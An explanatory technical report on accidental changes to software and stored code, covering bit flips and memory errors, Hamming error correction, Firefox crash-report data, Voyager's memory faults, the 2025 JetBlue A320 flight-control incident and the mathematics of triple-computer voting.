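# Can software change its own core code by accident? Documented cases and what they mean for self-modifying AI

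## What counts as core code, and how it can change by accident

Computer programs sometimes change, or start to behave differently, without anyone intending it. A memory chip can corrupt a bit, a processor can multiply two numbers wrongly, one program can overwrite part of another, or an update to a shared library can alter what an unchanged program does. Engineers have recorded such events in desktop computers, aircraft, spacecraft and data centres, and more recently in the training of large AI models. These events also matter for AI agents that edit their own programs, because an unintended change is harder to notice among routine edits.

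In this report, "core code" means the several layers of stored instructions and values that together determine what a system does. People who ask whether software could change itself by accident often call this "root code", but that is not a technical term. In computing, "root" usually means the administrator account on Linux and similar systems, and security engineers use "root of trust" for the component on which every later security check depends. Neither term refers to a central text that governs everything else a program does, and ordinary software has no such text.

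The lowest layer is firmware, software that sits permanently on a device and runs before or beneath the operating system. Almost every electronic device contains some, according to *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and much of it is rarely or never updated. The kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory and hardware, sits above the firmware. Program files hold machine instructions that the processor runs directly. A script is text that another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out, so its behaviour depends on both. Configuration is the stored settings that select what the code does, and NIST names it alongside firmware as something that drives a system's behaviour.

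An AI system built on a neural network has all these layers plus its weights and its standing instructions. The weights are numbers, learned in training, that determine how the network responds. The standing instructions are text that a developer or operator places before every task. New weights can produce a very different system even when the program that runs the network, which is mostly repeated arithmetic, stays the same.

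### Three different accidents

Accounts of software that "changed by itself" tend to run together three events with different causes and different remedies.

Sometimes the stored code itself changes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Static Keys* shows the machine code of a small function in which the hexadecimal byte 75 (01110101 in binary) means "jump if not equal". On the same processors, 74 (01110100) means "jump if equal". A single bit flip, in which a stored 1 becomes a 0 without any program writing it, would reverse the test. The kernel would then print a message in this function when an optional feature was off instead of when it was on. The damaged code is still valid, so the processor runs it without raising an error.

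In other cases, the stored code is intact but the machine executes it wrongly. A processor with a small defect may return wrong results for a few particular inputs without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Comparing the program file with the original won't reveal the fault, because the two are identical. But such a fault can also change stored code when the computation's output is itself core code. If a faulty processor makes an error while compiling a program or updating a network's weights, the error is saved in the program or weights and remains there after the processor is replaced.

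Software can also fail when its code and execution are both sound but something around them has changed. The computer scientist John Regehr describes several ways this can happen in a blog post on how software ages. An application that depends on a quirk of a library or the operating system can fail when an update removes the quirk, even if the update only fixes a mistake. A better compiler can make a program faster and so expose a timing fault that had always been there. Inputs can also change. Regehr's example is flight 501 of the Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996. Engineers had carried over its guidance software from the Ariane 4, and the software received flight data outside the range it could handle. One reader replied with the example of in-house Windows programs that worked on single-core machines but broke on multi-core ones.

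Configuration does not fit neatly into these categories. A setting is a stored value that helps determine what the system does, so it is core code in the broad sense, but changing it does not alter the program that reads it. For an operator checking whether the program is damaged, an altered setting counts as a change in the program's surroundings, and examining the program file will not reveal it.

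The phrase "bit rot" blurs the same distinction. The IT Law Wiki's *Bit rot* gives two definitions. The first, from a guide to audio preservation, is the corruption of data stored on media, a physical decay that occurs when electric charge leaks out of flash memory or when disks and tapes lose their magnetic orientation. The second, from a book on computer security, is the failure of a program after a long time although "nothing has changed", because its environment has changed in ways that nobody noticed. *Bit rot* in the Jargon File, an old glossary of programmers' slang, treats the decay as a joke explanation for the failures: "Software rot is the effect, bit rot the notional cause." The entry says that real physical processes can garble memory, but it wrongly calls cosmic rays a myth, since particles from cosmic rays do flip bits at ground level.

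### Software that changes itself on purpose

Self-modifying code, which alters its own instructions by design, is part of everyday computing, so a change in running code does not by itself mean that something has gone wrong.

The Linux kernel modifies its own code to save time. Some of its features are almost always off, and checking a variable to see whether they are on takes a little time on every pass. With a technique called static keys, the compiler replaces the check with a "no-op", a five-byte instruction that does nothing. When an administrator turns the feature on, the kernel overwrites the no-op with a jump to the extra code. This switch is slow, but the no-op takes almost no time to run. In a test reported by the kernel developers, the technique cut mispredicted branches by 12% and elapsed time by 1.4%.

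A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine instructions while the program runs, writes them into memory and has the processor run them. Most people use one whenever they open a web page. Common security rules restrict this practice. On Apple's computers, a protection called the Hardened Runtime blocks any page of memory whose code lacks a valid signature. Just-in-time compilers don't sign the code they generate, so Apple tells developers that they must request an exception. Apple's own processors also forbid memory that is writable and executable at once. A task record at OpenJDK, the project that develops the open version of Java, contains a proposal for its compiler to use a system function that switches a region of memory between writable and executable.

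Live patching replaces parts of a running kernel, so an administrator can repair a flaw without a reboot. In the process described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch*, the administrator loads a module that contains new versions of the faulty functions. The kernel then redirects calls from the start of each old function to its replacement. It switches one task at a time, normally waiting until the task is not in the middle of any affected function. The changeover usually takes a few seconds, but a stuck task can prolong it indefinitely, and both versions stay in use until it finishes.

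Live patching is also one of three Linux mechanisms that rewrite the running kernel, along with function tracing and kernel probes (breakpoints that developers insert to observe the code), and these mechanisms can interfere with each other. If a developer has placed a probe inside a function and a live patch then redirects that function, the probe stops having any effect. The probe and the patch are both deliberate changes, but disabling the probe is an unintended side effect. The documentation lists a warning for this case as unfinished work.

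Self-updating programs are the most familiar example of software that changes its own code by design. A browser or phone app downloads a new version of itself, checks the download's source, replaces its own files and restarts. A change is therefore accidental only if no person chose it and no design called for it. An inspector who finds altered code needs a record of the intended changes before drawing any conclusion.

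### The standard protections and their gaps

Operating systems divide memory into pages and give each page permissions. *Kernel Self-Protection*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, states that executable memory must not be writable. The rule was meant to stop attackers, but it works equally well against buggy programs, because a stray write to a code page causes a fault and leaves the page unchanged. The kernel makes exceptions for breakpoints and similar patches by making a page writable, changing it and then restoring the old permissions.

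A larger gap lies outside the code pages. Large areas of kernel memory hold function pointers, the addresses that determine what code runs next, and not all of them can be read-only. If an error overwrites one, the processor goes to the wrong place even though every instruction is intact. Page permissions also control only writes by software, so they can't stop a particle strike or a leaking memory cell from changing what the memory holds.

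A checksum can reveal that kind of damage. It is a short number that a program computes from some data, stores, and computes again later; if the two results differ, something has changed. The simplest form is the parity bit, the starting point of Hamming's *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950). The sender adds one bit, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. Any single flip makes the total odd, but a second flip makes it even again and hides the damage. Hamming calculated that if blocks are long enough to average one error each, about 37% arrive intact and about 18% contain exactly two errors, which parity misses.

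Longer checksums make such coincidences very rare. But a checksum can reveal damage only when someone recomputes it, so damage in a file that nobody opens can go unnoticed for years. If a program first computes the checksum after the damage has occurred, the damaged version will pass every later test.

Neither parity nor an ordinary checksum locates the error. According to the mathematics history archive MacTutor, Hamming left a long calculation running at Bell Telephone Laboratories one Friday in 1947 and found on Monday that it had failed early on. He reasoned that if the machine could detect an error, there should be a way for it to locate and correct it. His solution is the basis of error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with each piece of data.

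Hamming's example uses seven bits, four for data and three for checks. The number 12 is 1100 in binary, and those four digits go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flip in position 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each check bit makes the number of 1s even within its own group. The check in position 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The check in position 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the check in position 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. When the memory reads the damaged word it counts again:

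- Positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 hold 0, 1, 0, 0. The total is odd, so this check fails: write 1.
- Positions 2, 3, 6 and 7 hold 1, 1, 0, 0. The total is even, so this check passes: write 0 to the left of the 1.
- Positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 hold 1, 0, 0, 0. The total is odd, so this check fails: write 1 to the left again.

The result is 101, which is binary for 5, so the memory flips the fifth bit back, restoring the number 12. This works because Hamming chose the groups by the binary form of the position numbers. Position 5 is 101, so it belongs only to the groups of the checks in positions 1 and 4, and only an error in that position makes exactly those two checks fail.

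With *k* check bits and *m* data bits, the checks must distinguish *m* + *k* + 1 cases, an error in any one of the *m* + *k* positions or no error at all, which requires 2^*k* ≥ *m* + *k* + 1. Four data bits need three check bits. The proportion of check bits falls quickly as the data gets longer, since 64 data bits need only seven.

This version fails when two bits flip. If positions 5 and 6 both change, the word becomes 0111010 and the three checks give 011, binary for 3. The memory then "repairs" position 3, which was correct, and returns 0101010, the valid code for 2. Hamming added one more bit, a parity check over the whole word. After two flips, the overall parity is still even but at least one of the other checks fails, so the memory can report a double error, though it can't repair it. Three flips can still be mistaken for one. If positions 3, 5 and 6 all change, the overall parity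 is odd and the other three checks pass, which is also the pattern for a harmless error in the extra bit. The memory therefore logs a successful repair and returns 2 instead of 12.

Multiple flips in one word are rare, and error-correcting memory removes most of the danger from isolated ones. Its other limit is that it can't detect a wrong value written by a faulty program or processor, because it computes the check bits from whatever value it receives.

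Signed start-up code protects a machine as it boots. The manufacturer signs each piece of software with a secret key, and the device checks the signature before running it. A small component fixed in hardware checks the firmware, the firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, and that program checks the kernel. Changing a single bit makes a signature invalid. NIST's firmware guidelines combine this protection with detection of unauthorised changes and with recovery. *Firmware Resiliency*, a page from the open-source firmware project OpenPRoT, describes recovery as a return to a known good state after an attack or corruption. But a start-up check cannot detect changes made afterwards, and servers can run for months between restarts. A signature also shows where code came from but not whether it is correct, so a device will run a faulty release if the manufacturer has signed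 it.

None of these measures detects a processor that miscalculates while running intact code, or a change in the environment of a sound program. Designers of critical systems guard against miscalculation by having several computers do the same work and vote on the result. A change in the environment is usually discovered only when a test fails or a user notices the software behaving differently.

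Hamming observed that an undetected failure in a digital computer makes every later operation suspect, whereas a detected one stops work until someone has found and corrected it. For any accidental change, it therefore matters whether the altered software kept running and what revealed the change. An immediate crash reveals the damage and limits it, but a program that keeps running can save wrong results, pass them to other machines and copy them into backups. How long this continues depends on whether the fault is found through a built-in check, a comparison with a good copy or somebody's suspicion.

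## Bit flips in ordinary computers: the Firefox crash reports

Most desktop computers, laptops and phones lack error-correcting memory, so they keep no record of bit flips. Browser crash reports provide indirect evidence of them. When Firefox crashes, the user can send its developer, Mozilla, a report containing the state of the processor and parts of the program's memory. In March 2026 Gabriele Svelto, the engineer in charge of Firefox's stability, published figures from these reports in a social media thread. Mozilla had received about 470,000 reports in a week, and about 25,000 of them, roughly one in twenty, showed signs of a bit flip.

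Svelto thinks the real number is at least twice as high, because his method misses many flips. If so, hardware defects cause up to 10% of all Firefox crashes. Excluding crashes in which the computer had run out of memory or another resource raises the share to about 15%. Both percentages depend on his judgement of how many flips the method misses, and only the 25,000 is a count.

### How Mozilla recognises a flip

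A program stores many of the addresses of its data in memory. If a bit flips in one of them, the program will probably try to use memory that the operating system has not given it, and the system will stop the program. The source code in docs.rs' *minidump-processor 0.26.1* shows that Mozilla's tool flips one bit of the address that failed, checks whether the result lies in memory that the program could legitimately use, and then tries the next bit. Ordinary addresses on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors have 48 bits, so this takes 48 attempts. If any of them succeeds, the tool records a possible bit flip.

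Suppose Firefox needs the hexadecimal address 7F3A10002040, but the copy in memory has become 7E3A10002040. The last bit of the F (1111 in binary) has changed from 1 to 0, making it an E (1110). There is nothing at the second address, so Firefox crashes. When the tool flips that bit back, it gets an address inside Firefox's memory.

A random wrong address would rarely pass this test. A program that occupies 4 GiB uses one in 65,536 of the possible 48-bit addresses, so 48 attempts have less than a 0.1% chance of finding an address in use. Ordinary bugs are more likely to cause false alarms, because they tend to produce addresses close to valid ones. Mozilla's developers have discussed one example, in which a program runs past the end of a block of memory into a guard page, an empty page that exists to catch such overruns. Changing one bit of that address can produce an address inside the block.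 Svelto says that false alarms are rare in practice. The tool also gives each suspected flip a confidence score, which depends partly on how many of the processor's registers hold values near the corrected address, according to the documentation on docs.rs.

The method misses flips that don't produce a bad address. It also misses many flips in the parts of Firefox written in the programming language Rust, because Rust programs often detect an inconsistent value and stop in an orderly way, after the evidence of the original flip is gone.

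Since version 137, released in 2025, Firefox has also tested memory directly after the whole browser crashes. Svelto had proposed the test in a Mozilla bug report, *Add memory checking to the out-of-process crash generator*. It writes patterns into memory and reads them back, covering at most 1 GiB in no more than 3 seconds. Svelto reported that the test found one hardware fault for every two crashes he attributed to a bit flip. That is a high rate for such a brief test, which covers at most a sixteenth of the memory in a 16 GiB computer. He did not report how often the test finds faults after crashes without signs of a flip, a comparison that would show how well those signs identify faulty machines.

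The sample has other weaknesses. Users choose whether to send reports, and computers with failing memory crash more often than healthy ones, so one crash in twenty doesn't mean that one computer in twenty has bad memory. Mozilla deliberately collects nothing that would identify a user, which makes it hard to work out how many computers are responsible. Svelto's impression is that a machine with bad memory seldom sends many reports, because it typically has only one bad bit. He also can't tell worn-out chips from chips that their owners have run too fast. He planned an article with a detailed analysis, but said in the thread that he never had time to write it.

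### Failing chips in servers

Svelto believes that particle strikes cause very few of these flips. In his data, the flips correlate much more strongly with the age of the machine, which suggests that memory chips are wearing out. Researchers who studied servers have also found that damaged chips cause most memory errors.

*DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) reports error counts from most of Google's servers between January 2006 and June 2008. These servers had error-correcting memory, so the hardware could log the flips it repaired. Each year about a third of the machines and over 8% of the memory modules had at least one correctable error. About 1.3% of machines had an error that the hardware detected but could not repair.

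The average rate was 25,000 to 70,000 errors per megabit in a billion hours of operation. For a 1 GB module, that is roughly 1,800 to 5,000 errors a year. About nine in ten modules had no errors, and a few bad ones account for the high average. Among modules with errors, the worst fifth produced over 94% of the total. A module with one error was 13 to 228 times as likely as an error-free one to have another in the same month. Random strikes would not cluster like this, so the researchers concluded that permanent defects probably caused most of the errors.

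However, counting errors exaggerates the role of permanent defects. A stuck memory cell can produce an error every time the computer reads it, whereas a cell that flipped once holds a correct value again after the computer overwrites it. In *A Study of DRAM Failures in the Field* (2012), Sridharan and Liberty counted faults instead of errors. They followed Jaguar, a supercomputer with 18,688 nodes at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for 11 months. Its hardware read all the memory every few hours and wrote back corrected values, so an error that kept returning to the same place indicated a damaged chip. Permanent and intermittent faults together still made up at least 70% of memory failures.

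A trial at Facebook supports this. Engineers made thousands of servers stop using memory pages that had produced errors, and the error rate fell by as much as 67% (Meza, 2018, *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures*). That would not have happened if errors were equally likely to occur anywhere in memory.

Permanent faults may make up an even larger share of memory faults as memory cells have shrunk. *Cerberus* (2026), a paper on error correction, concludes this from recent field studies and adds that errors increasingly affect several neighbouring bits. In DDR5, a recent generation of memory, most errors stay within a small region, typically up to 16 bits per access. The extended Hamming code described earlier can repair only one wrong bit per word. With stronger codes, memory can keep working even if an entire chip fails, and Sridharan and Liberty calculated that Jaguar's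 code cut node failures from uncorrected errors by a factor of 42 compared with single-bit correction.

The evidence on ageing is mixed. Errors in Google's memory modules became more frequent after 10 to 18 months of use, but Siddiqua, Sridharan and colleagues found no sign of ageing in a system they monitored for five years (*Lifetime memory reliability data from the field*). Neither result settles the question for home computers. Svelto points out that servers have cleaner power, controlled temperatures and lower clock speeds, and are replaced sooner, so the same chip may last longer in a data centre than in a laptop.

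### What a flip does to an instruction

Most of a computer's memory holds data, and many flips there have no visible effect. Flips in core code are less common, but Mozilla has recorded some. McCormack (2018), in *Checking minidumps for memory corruption*, investigated a group of Firefox crashes, about 25 a day, all in one function but at different points and with different errors. In one report, a debugger compared the code in memory with the file Mozilla had shipped and found a single wrong byte, A9 instead of 89, a difference of one bit.

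The byte 89 had begun a four-byte instruction that stored a value in memory. A9 begins a five-byte instruction, so the processor also read the first byte of the next instruction, a jump, as part of it. The processor then treated the jump's remaining byte and parts of the following two instructions as one instruction. That instruction tried to read from an address where Firefox had no memory, and the program crashed. McCormack found some corruption in all the other reports he checked from the group, but he couldn't tell whether bad memory, a bad disk or a cosmic ray had caused it.

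Mozilla's developers considered making this comparison for every crash. A developer called dbaron filed a request titled *Annotate crashes when the code in memory around the crashing instruction differs*. In the discussion under it, Will Kahn-Greene described running McCormack's comparison tool on 100 reports. The tool found altered code in 32 of them, which McCormack thought was too many. Windows adjusts some addresses as it loads a program, and the tool had already mistaken such adjustments for damage once. The developers also suspected that antivirus software was deliberately rewriting parts of Firefox in memory. A mismatch of a single bit is much stronger evidence of a hardware fault than a mismatch of many bytes.

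A bit flip in an instruction doesn't always cause a crash. The earlier example of a flip that reverses a test used the byte 74. On x86 processors, the family used in most PCs, this byte means "jump if equal". A program typically compares two numbers and uses this instruction to jump to another part of the code if they match. The byte after 74 gives how far to jump. In binary, 74 is 01110100, and a single flip can turn it into any of eight other bytes.

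| New byte | Binary | Instruction | Effect in an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 01110101 | jump if not equal | makes the opposite decision every time |
| 76 | 01110110 | jump if below or equal | also jumps when the first number is smaller |
| 70 | 01110000 | jump if overflow | almost never jumps |
| 7C | 01111100 | jump if less | jumps when the first number is smaller, but not when they match |
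| 64 | 01100100 | segment prefix | modifies the next instruction and treats the distance as code |
| 54 | 01010100 | push | stores an extra value and treats the distance as code |
| 34 | 00110100 | exclusive-or | never jumps, and may change a value in a register |
| F4 | 11110100 | halt | crashes at once |

Only the kernel may use the halt instruction, so the processor stops any other program that tries to run it. Neither the segment prefix nor the push uses the distance byte, so the processor reads that byte as the start of the next instruction and misreads what follows, as happened with the damaged byte in Firefox. This will often cause a crash.

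With the other five bytes, the instruction is still two bytes long, so the processor reads everything after it correctly and the program keeps running with a different rule. For example, a login program might count wrong passwords and jump to the code that locks the account when the count equals five. If 74 becomes 75, 76 or 7C, the program locks the account after the first wrong password, and users will soon complain. If it becomes 70, the program never locks an account, so an attacker can keep guessing passwords indefinitely without honest users noticing anything wrong.

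These proportions apply only to this byte, and flips elsewhere can have quite different effects. But Mozilla's method would miss a flip of this kind unless it led to a bad address, and a program that never crashes sends no report.

Flips in data can also change a program's behaviour. A crash report in Mozilla's bug database shows a web address whose site name should have started at position 8, just after "https://". The stored position was 33,554,440, which differs from 8 by one bit. The developer who examined the report suspected a random bit flip.

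### How a flip becomes permanent

Damage to code in memory normally disappears when the computer restarts. The operating system loads a program by copying its file from disk into memory, and does not write the code back. It may keep the copy in memory after the program closes and reuse it at the next launch, so the damage can remain until the computer restarts and the system has to read the file again. The new copy will usually be undamaged even if the memory chip has a permanent fault, because the bad cell will probably hold different data.

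The damage becomes permanent if a program writes the altered data to disk. For core code, this can happen mainly during installation, updating or copying. An installer might unpack a program file in memory, where a faulty cell changes one byte, and then save the altered file. Every later start would load the wrong instruction, even after someone replaced the faulty memory. Any backup or copy of that file would also contain the error.

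A developer who had worked on the installer for World of Warcraft replied to Svelto's thread. The installer unpacked and repacked the game's files, which could keep a computer busy for an hour, and faulty machines became a serious problem. Users often refused to believe that their hardware was at fault, because the computer had seemed stable for a year.

An installer that verifies a download's signature before unpacking it cannot detect a bit flip that happens during unpacking. A file system that stores checksums with its data won't detect the flip either, because it computes the checksums from the already damaged file. Svelto still recommends such file systems because they make people more likely to discover faulty hardware before it does lasting damage.

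Restarting the computer can help show whether the damage is in the file or only in memory, because an error in the file will return and one only in memory usually won't. A more reliable test is to compare the installed file with a known good version. Svelto proposed this for Firefox in *Make the crash reporter client tell the user to re-install Firefox*, so that the crash reporter could recognise a corrupted installation and advise the user to replace it. The request is still open.

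Data can also change after it has reached the disk. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises a 2008 study of 1.53 million drives at the storage company NetApp. Over 41 months, the researchers recorded more than 400,000 cases in which stored data did not match its checksum, an average of about one for every four drives. Nearline drives, cheaper models for bulk storage, had ten times the corruption rate of enterprise drives.

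## Radiation and flight computers: Voyager and the Airbus A320

Particle strikes cause few of the bit flips in desktop computers. They matter more in aircraft, which fly above much of the atmosphere that would absorb the particles, and in spacecraft, which have no such protection. A fast particle leaves a trail of electric charge as it passes through a chip. If enough charge collects in one memory cell, the stored bit changes, which is called a single event upset. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, distinguishes such "soft errors" from hard errors, in which the strike permanently damages the chip. A soft error leaves no trace except the wrong bit, so engineers can rarely prove afterwards that a particle caused it.

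### The Voyager spacecraft

On 22 April 2010, data from Voyager 2, then nearly 14 billion kilometres from Earth, began arriving in a pattern that mission managers could not decode. *Engineers Diagnosing Voyager 2 Data System* (2010), a series of updates from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission for NASA, describes the diagnosis. Engineers could not send commands until 30 April because of a planned manoeuvre, and signals took nearly 13 hours to travel each way. The first replies showed that the spacecraft was basically healthy and that the fault was in the flight data system, the computer that formats data for transmission.

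The engineers then had the spacecraft transmit that computer's entire memory to compare it with what should have been there. The readout arrived on 12 May, and one location held a 1 instead of a 0. To check that this explained the symptoms, they made the same change on a computer at JPL, and its effect matched the data from the spacecraft. They reset the bit by radio on 19 May, and usable science data returned on 23 May, a month after the trouble began.

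Lakdawalla (2010), writing while the engineers were still searching, explained that a command could correct a flipped bit but not a failed one. The reset worked, so the memory cell was sound, as one would expect after a single event upset. However, JPL did not name a cause or say whether the bit belonged to an instruction or to a stored value that the instructions used.

The later failure on Voyager 1 certainly affected code. From 14 November 2023 the spacecraft still received commands and otherwise operated normally, but it transmitted only "a repeating pattern of ones and zeros", according to NASA, as quoted in Scientific American. According to EEJournal, engineers sent a command on 1 March 2024 that reset the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. Two days later they noticed that part of the signal looked different from the rest. An engineer at NASA's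 Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft, decoded it and found a copy of the flight data computer's memory, including its program.

About 3% of that memory was corrupted. The engineers traced the damage to a single chip, but NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* leaves open whether a particle hit it or it wore out after 46 years. They could not repair the chip, and no free stretch of memory was long enough for all the code it had held, so they divided the code into sections and stored these in different places. They also had to edit the code. If an instruction tells the computer to continue at location 500, and that code has moved to 900, the instruction must change too.

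The engineers began with the code that packages data about the spacecraft's condition, and transmitted it on 18 April 2024. A signal took about 22½ hours each way, so they learned on 20 April that the change had worked. They could then check the spacecraft's health for the first time in five months, NASA reported, and they planned to move the code for the science data over the following weeks.

Both computers kept running with altered memory, and people on Earth noticed quickly because the damage affected almost everything the spacecraft sent.

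### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 carrying 124 people from Cancun to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots, and it lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text posted on an unofficial site as NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025).

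Computers move the A320's control surfaces in response to commands from the pilots or the autopilot. Two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, control pitch and roll. ELAC 2 normally moves the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, and ELAC 1 takes over if it fails. Based on flight recorder data, JetBlue's defect report, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identifies ELAC 2 as the cause of the descent. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), the descent lasted about 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other.

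Airbus announced its finding on 28 November. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), describes a vulnerability to solar flares in ELAC B hardware running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and put more load on the aircraft than its structure can bear. Earlier software on ELAC B did not have the problem, and neither did any version on a different type of hardware, ELAC E. Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. Mechanics could load it into some computers but had to replace others.

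The European Union's aviation regulator made this mandatory the same day in an emergency directive (EASA, 2025). Airbus said about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025). In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 needed new software or computers. A replacement directive, EASA's *Flight Controls* (2026), took effect in July 2026. It still bars L104 from the affected aircraft but allows newer ELACs as well as L103+.

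### How an update can make a computer more vulnerable

Software can determine what happens after a particle hits a chip, though not how often particles hit. If a program reads a sensor 50 times a second and overwrites the old value each time, a flipped bit in that value lasts a fiftieth of a second at most. If an update adds a function that stores a value at take-off and relies on it for the whole flight, a flipped bit in the stored value can affect every calculation that uses it until landing. An update can also remove a check, or make the program send a result to a control surface without first comparing it with another computer's.

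Airliners typically have error-correcting memory, but Daniels points out that it does not cover upsets in the processor's registers and cache. Radiation-hardened processors resist upsets better, but they are larger, heavier and slower and need more power, so airliners do not use them. Software therefore has to provide part of the protection.

Daniels helped write the landing gear software for the larger Airbus A380. His team identified the critical data and kept three copies of each item, one of them with every bit reversed. The number 12, for example, is 00001100 in eight bits, so the program would store that pattern twice and 11110011 once. If a particle changes one copy, the program can detect the mismatch and restore the value from the other two. The reversed copy also helps detect a fault that forces the same bit to 1 in all three places, which three identical copies would miss because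 they would all hold the same wrong number.

Daniels lists other protections, including recomputing checksums over critical memory, repeating calculations and checking that an address is within range before using it. He suspects that L104 added a function without enough of these protections, and that the other computers did not cross-check it. He presents this as a guess, because Airbus had released no further details when he wrote in May 2026.

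Airbus's alert covers all the newer "neo" models with L104, but older models only if they have upturned wingtips called sharklets or an active load alleviation function, which reduces the forces on the wings. The older aircraft that Airbus left out had the same software. This is a small clue that the weakness may lie in something L104 does only in certain configurations.

### Doubts about the solar explanation

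There was no "intense solar radiation" that day, although Airbus blamed it in its public statement. Researchers at the University of Surrey found that the aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude, according to Astronomy. The aviation consultancy Visual Approach (2025) found that satellite counts of protons from the Sun were unusually low on 30 October and through the week before. A strong solar storm arrived on 12 November, when airlines were still flying with L104, and the consultancy knew of no similar incident during it.

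The Sun was quiet on 30 October, which is good evidence against a solar flare as the cause. The lack of incidents on 12 November is weaker evidence, because an upset has to hit a particular bit at a moment when it matters, and that may be unlikely even in a storm. The satellite counts also include many protons that the atmosphere stops far above any airliner.

A particle could still have caused the incident. Matthew Owens, a space physicist at the University of Reading, told Astronomy that cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive constantly and can occasionally have the same effect. Airbus's alert is compatible with this explanation, since Airbus described a vulnerability and did not claim that a flare occurred during the flight.

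The fault may also have had nothing to do with radiation. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, and allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring ELAC fault that caused uncommanded changes of pitch, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. If the allegation is true, a software or hardware defect would be a more likely cause than a rare radiation strike, but no court or investigator has confirmed it.

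The NTSB has not determined whether a bit flipped on flight 1230, and the available documents do not show it either way. It published a preliminary report on 29 January 2026. In late August, NTSB Reports labelled its copy of the record "factual report", which suggests a later stage, but the text still described the investigation as ongoing. The text cites Airbus's concern about the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. EASA's directive of July 2026 does not mention radiation either and refers only to a malfunction of the ELAC.

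### Voting among three computers

The main defence against upsets in aircraft is redundancy. In triple modular redundancy, three computers perform the same calculation, and a component called a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If a particle corrupts one computer, the voter still passes on the correct answer from the other two.

Suppose each computer fails with probability *p* during some period, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The majority fails in two cases:

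- Exactly two computers fail. There are three possible pairs, and each has probability *p*²(1 − *p*), which gives 3*p*²(1 − *p*).
- All three fail, with probability *p*³.

The sum is 3*p*² − 3*p*³ + *p*³, or 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| One computer fails | The majority fails | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | about 4 times |
| 0.01 | 0.000298 | about 34 times |
| 0.001 | 0.000002998 | about 334 times |

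With *p* = 0.001, the majority fails about three times in a million. Voting helps most when the computers are reliable, and it raises the chance of failure if each computer fails more than half the time. The formula slightly overstates the risk of a wrong result, because it assumes that two failed computers give the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, the voter finds no majority and can raise an alarm.

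The longer a computer runs with a flipped bit, the more likely a second one is to fail before the first is corrected. Designers therefore want to reset or correct an outvoted computer quickly, so that all three are working before the next strike.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The formula assumes a perfect voter, but a voter is hardware and can fail too. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could be reliable if every part, including the parts that correct errors, sometimes gave a wrong result.

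One of his designs uses a majority gate, a simple component that receives three signals and outputs the value that at least two of them share. Let each incoming signal be wrong with probability *η*, and let the gate itself give the opposite of the right output with probability *ε*. The majority of the inputs is wrong with probability *M* = 3*η*² − 2*η*³, as before. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails:

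(1 − *ε*)*M* + *ε*(1 − *M*) = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

If each gate fails one time in a thousand and the incoming signals are wrong 1% of the time, one round of voting cuts the error to about 0.13%, and a second cuts it to about 0.1005%. Further rounds leave it just above 0.1%, the error rate of a single gate. Without voting, errors build up, and a signal copied by 1,000 such gates in a row comes out wrong about 43% of the time.

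This works only if *ε* is below one sixth. With less reliable gates, each round adds more errors than it removes, and the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss. The gates must also fail independently, and the machine must correct errors throughout the computation, because correcting them only at the end is too late.

The amount of hardware triples with each stage, because the three signals entering a gate have to come from separate copies of all the earlier circuitry. Von Neumann's second design avoids this growth by carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and repeatedly taking majorities among randomly chosen wires. The machine reads the result from the whole bundle, so its reliability is not limited by one final gate. A designer can make the chance of a wrong result as small as desired by adding wires, but von Neumann estimated that useful machines would need thousands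 of wires per signal.

His proof also assumes that the design is correct. It covers parts that fail at random, but extra copies don't protect against a design error they all share.

### When the failures are not independent

Even a few shared failures remove most of the benefit of voting. Suppose again that each of three computers fails with probability 0.001, but that one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects all three at once. These shared failures make the vote fail ten times in a million, raising its total failure rate from three in a million to about thirteen.

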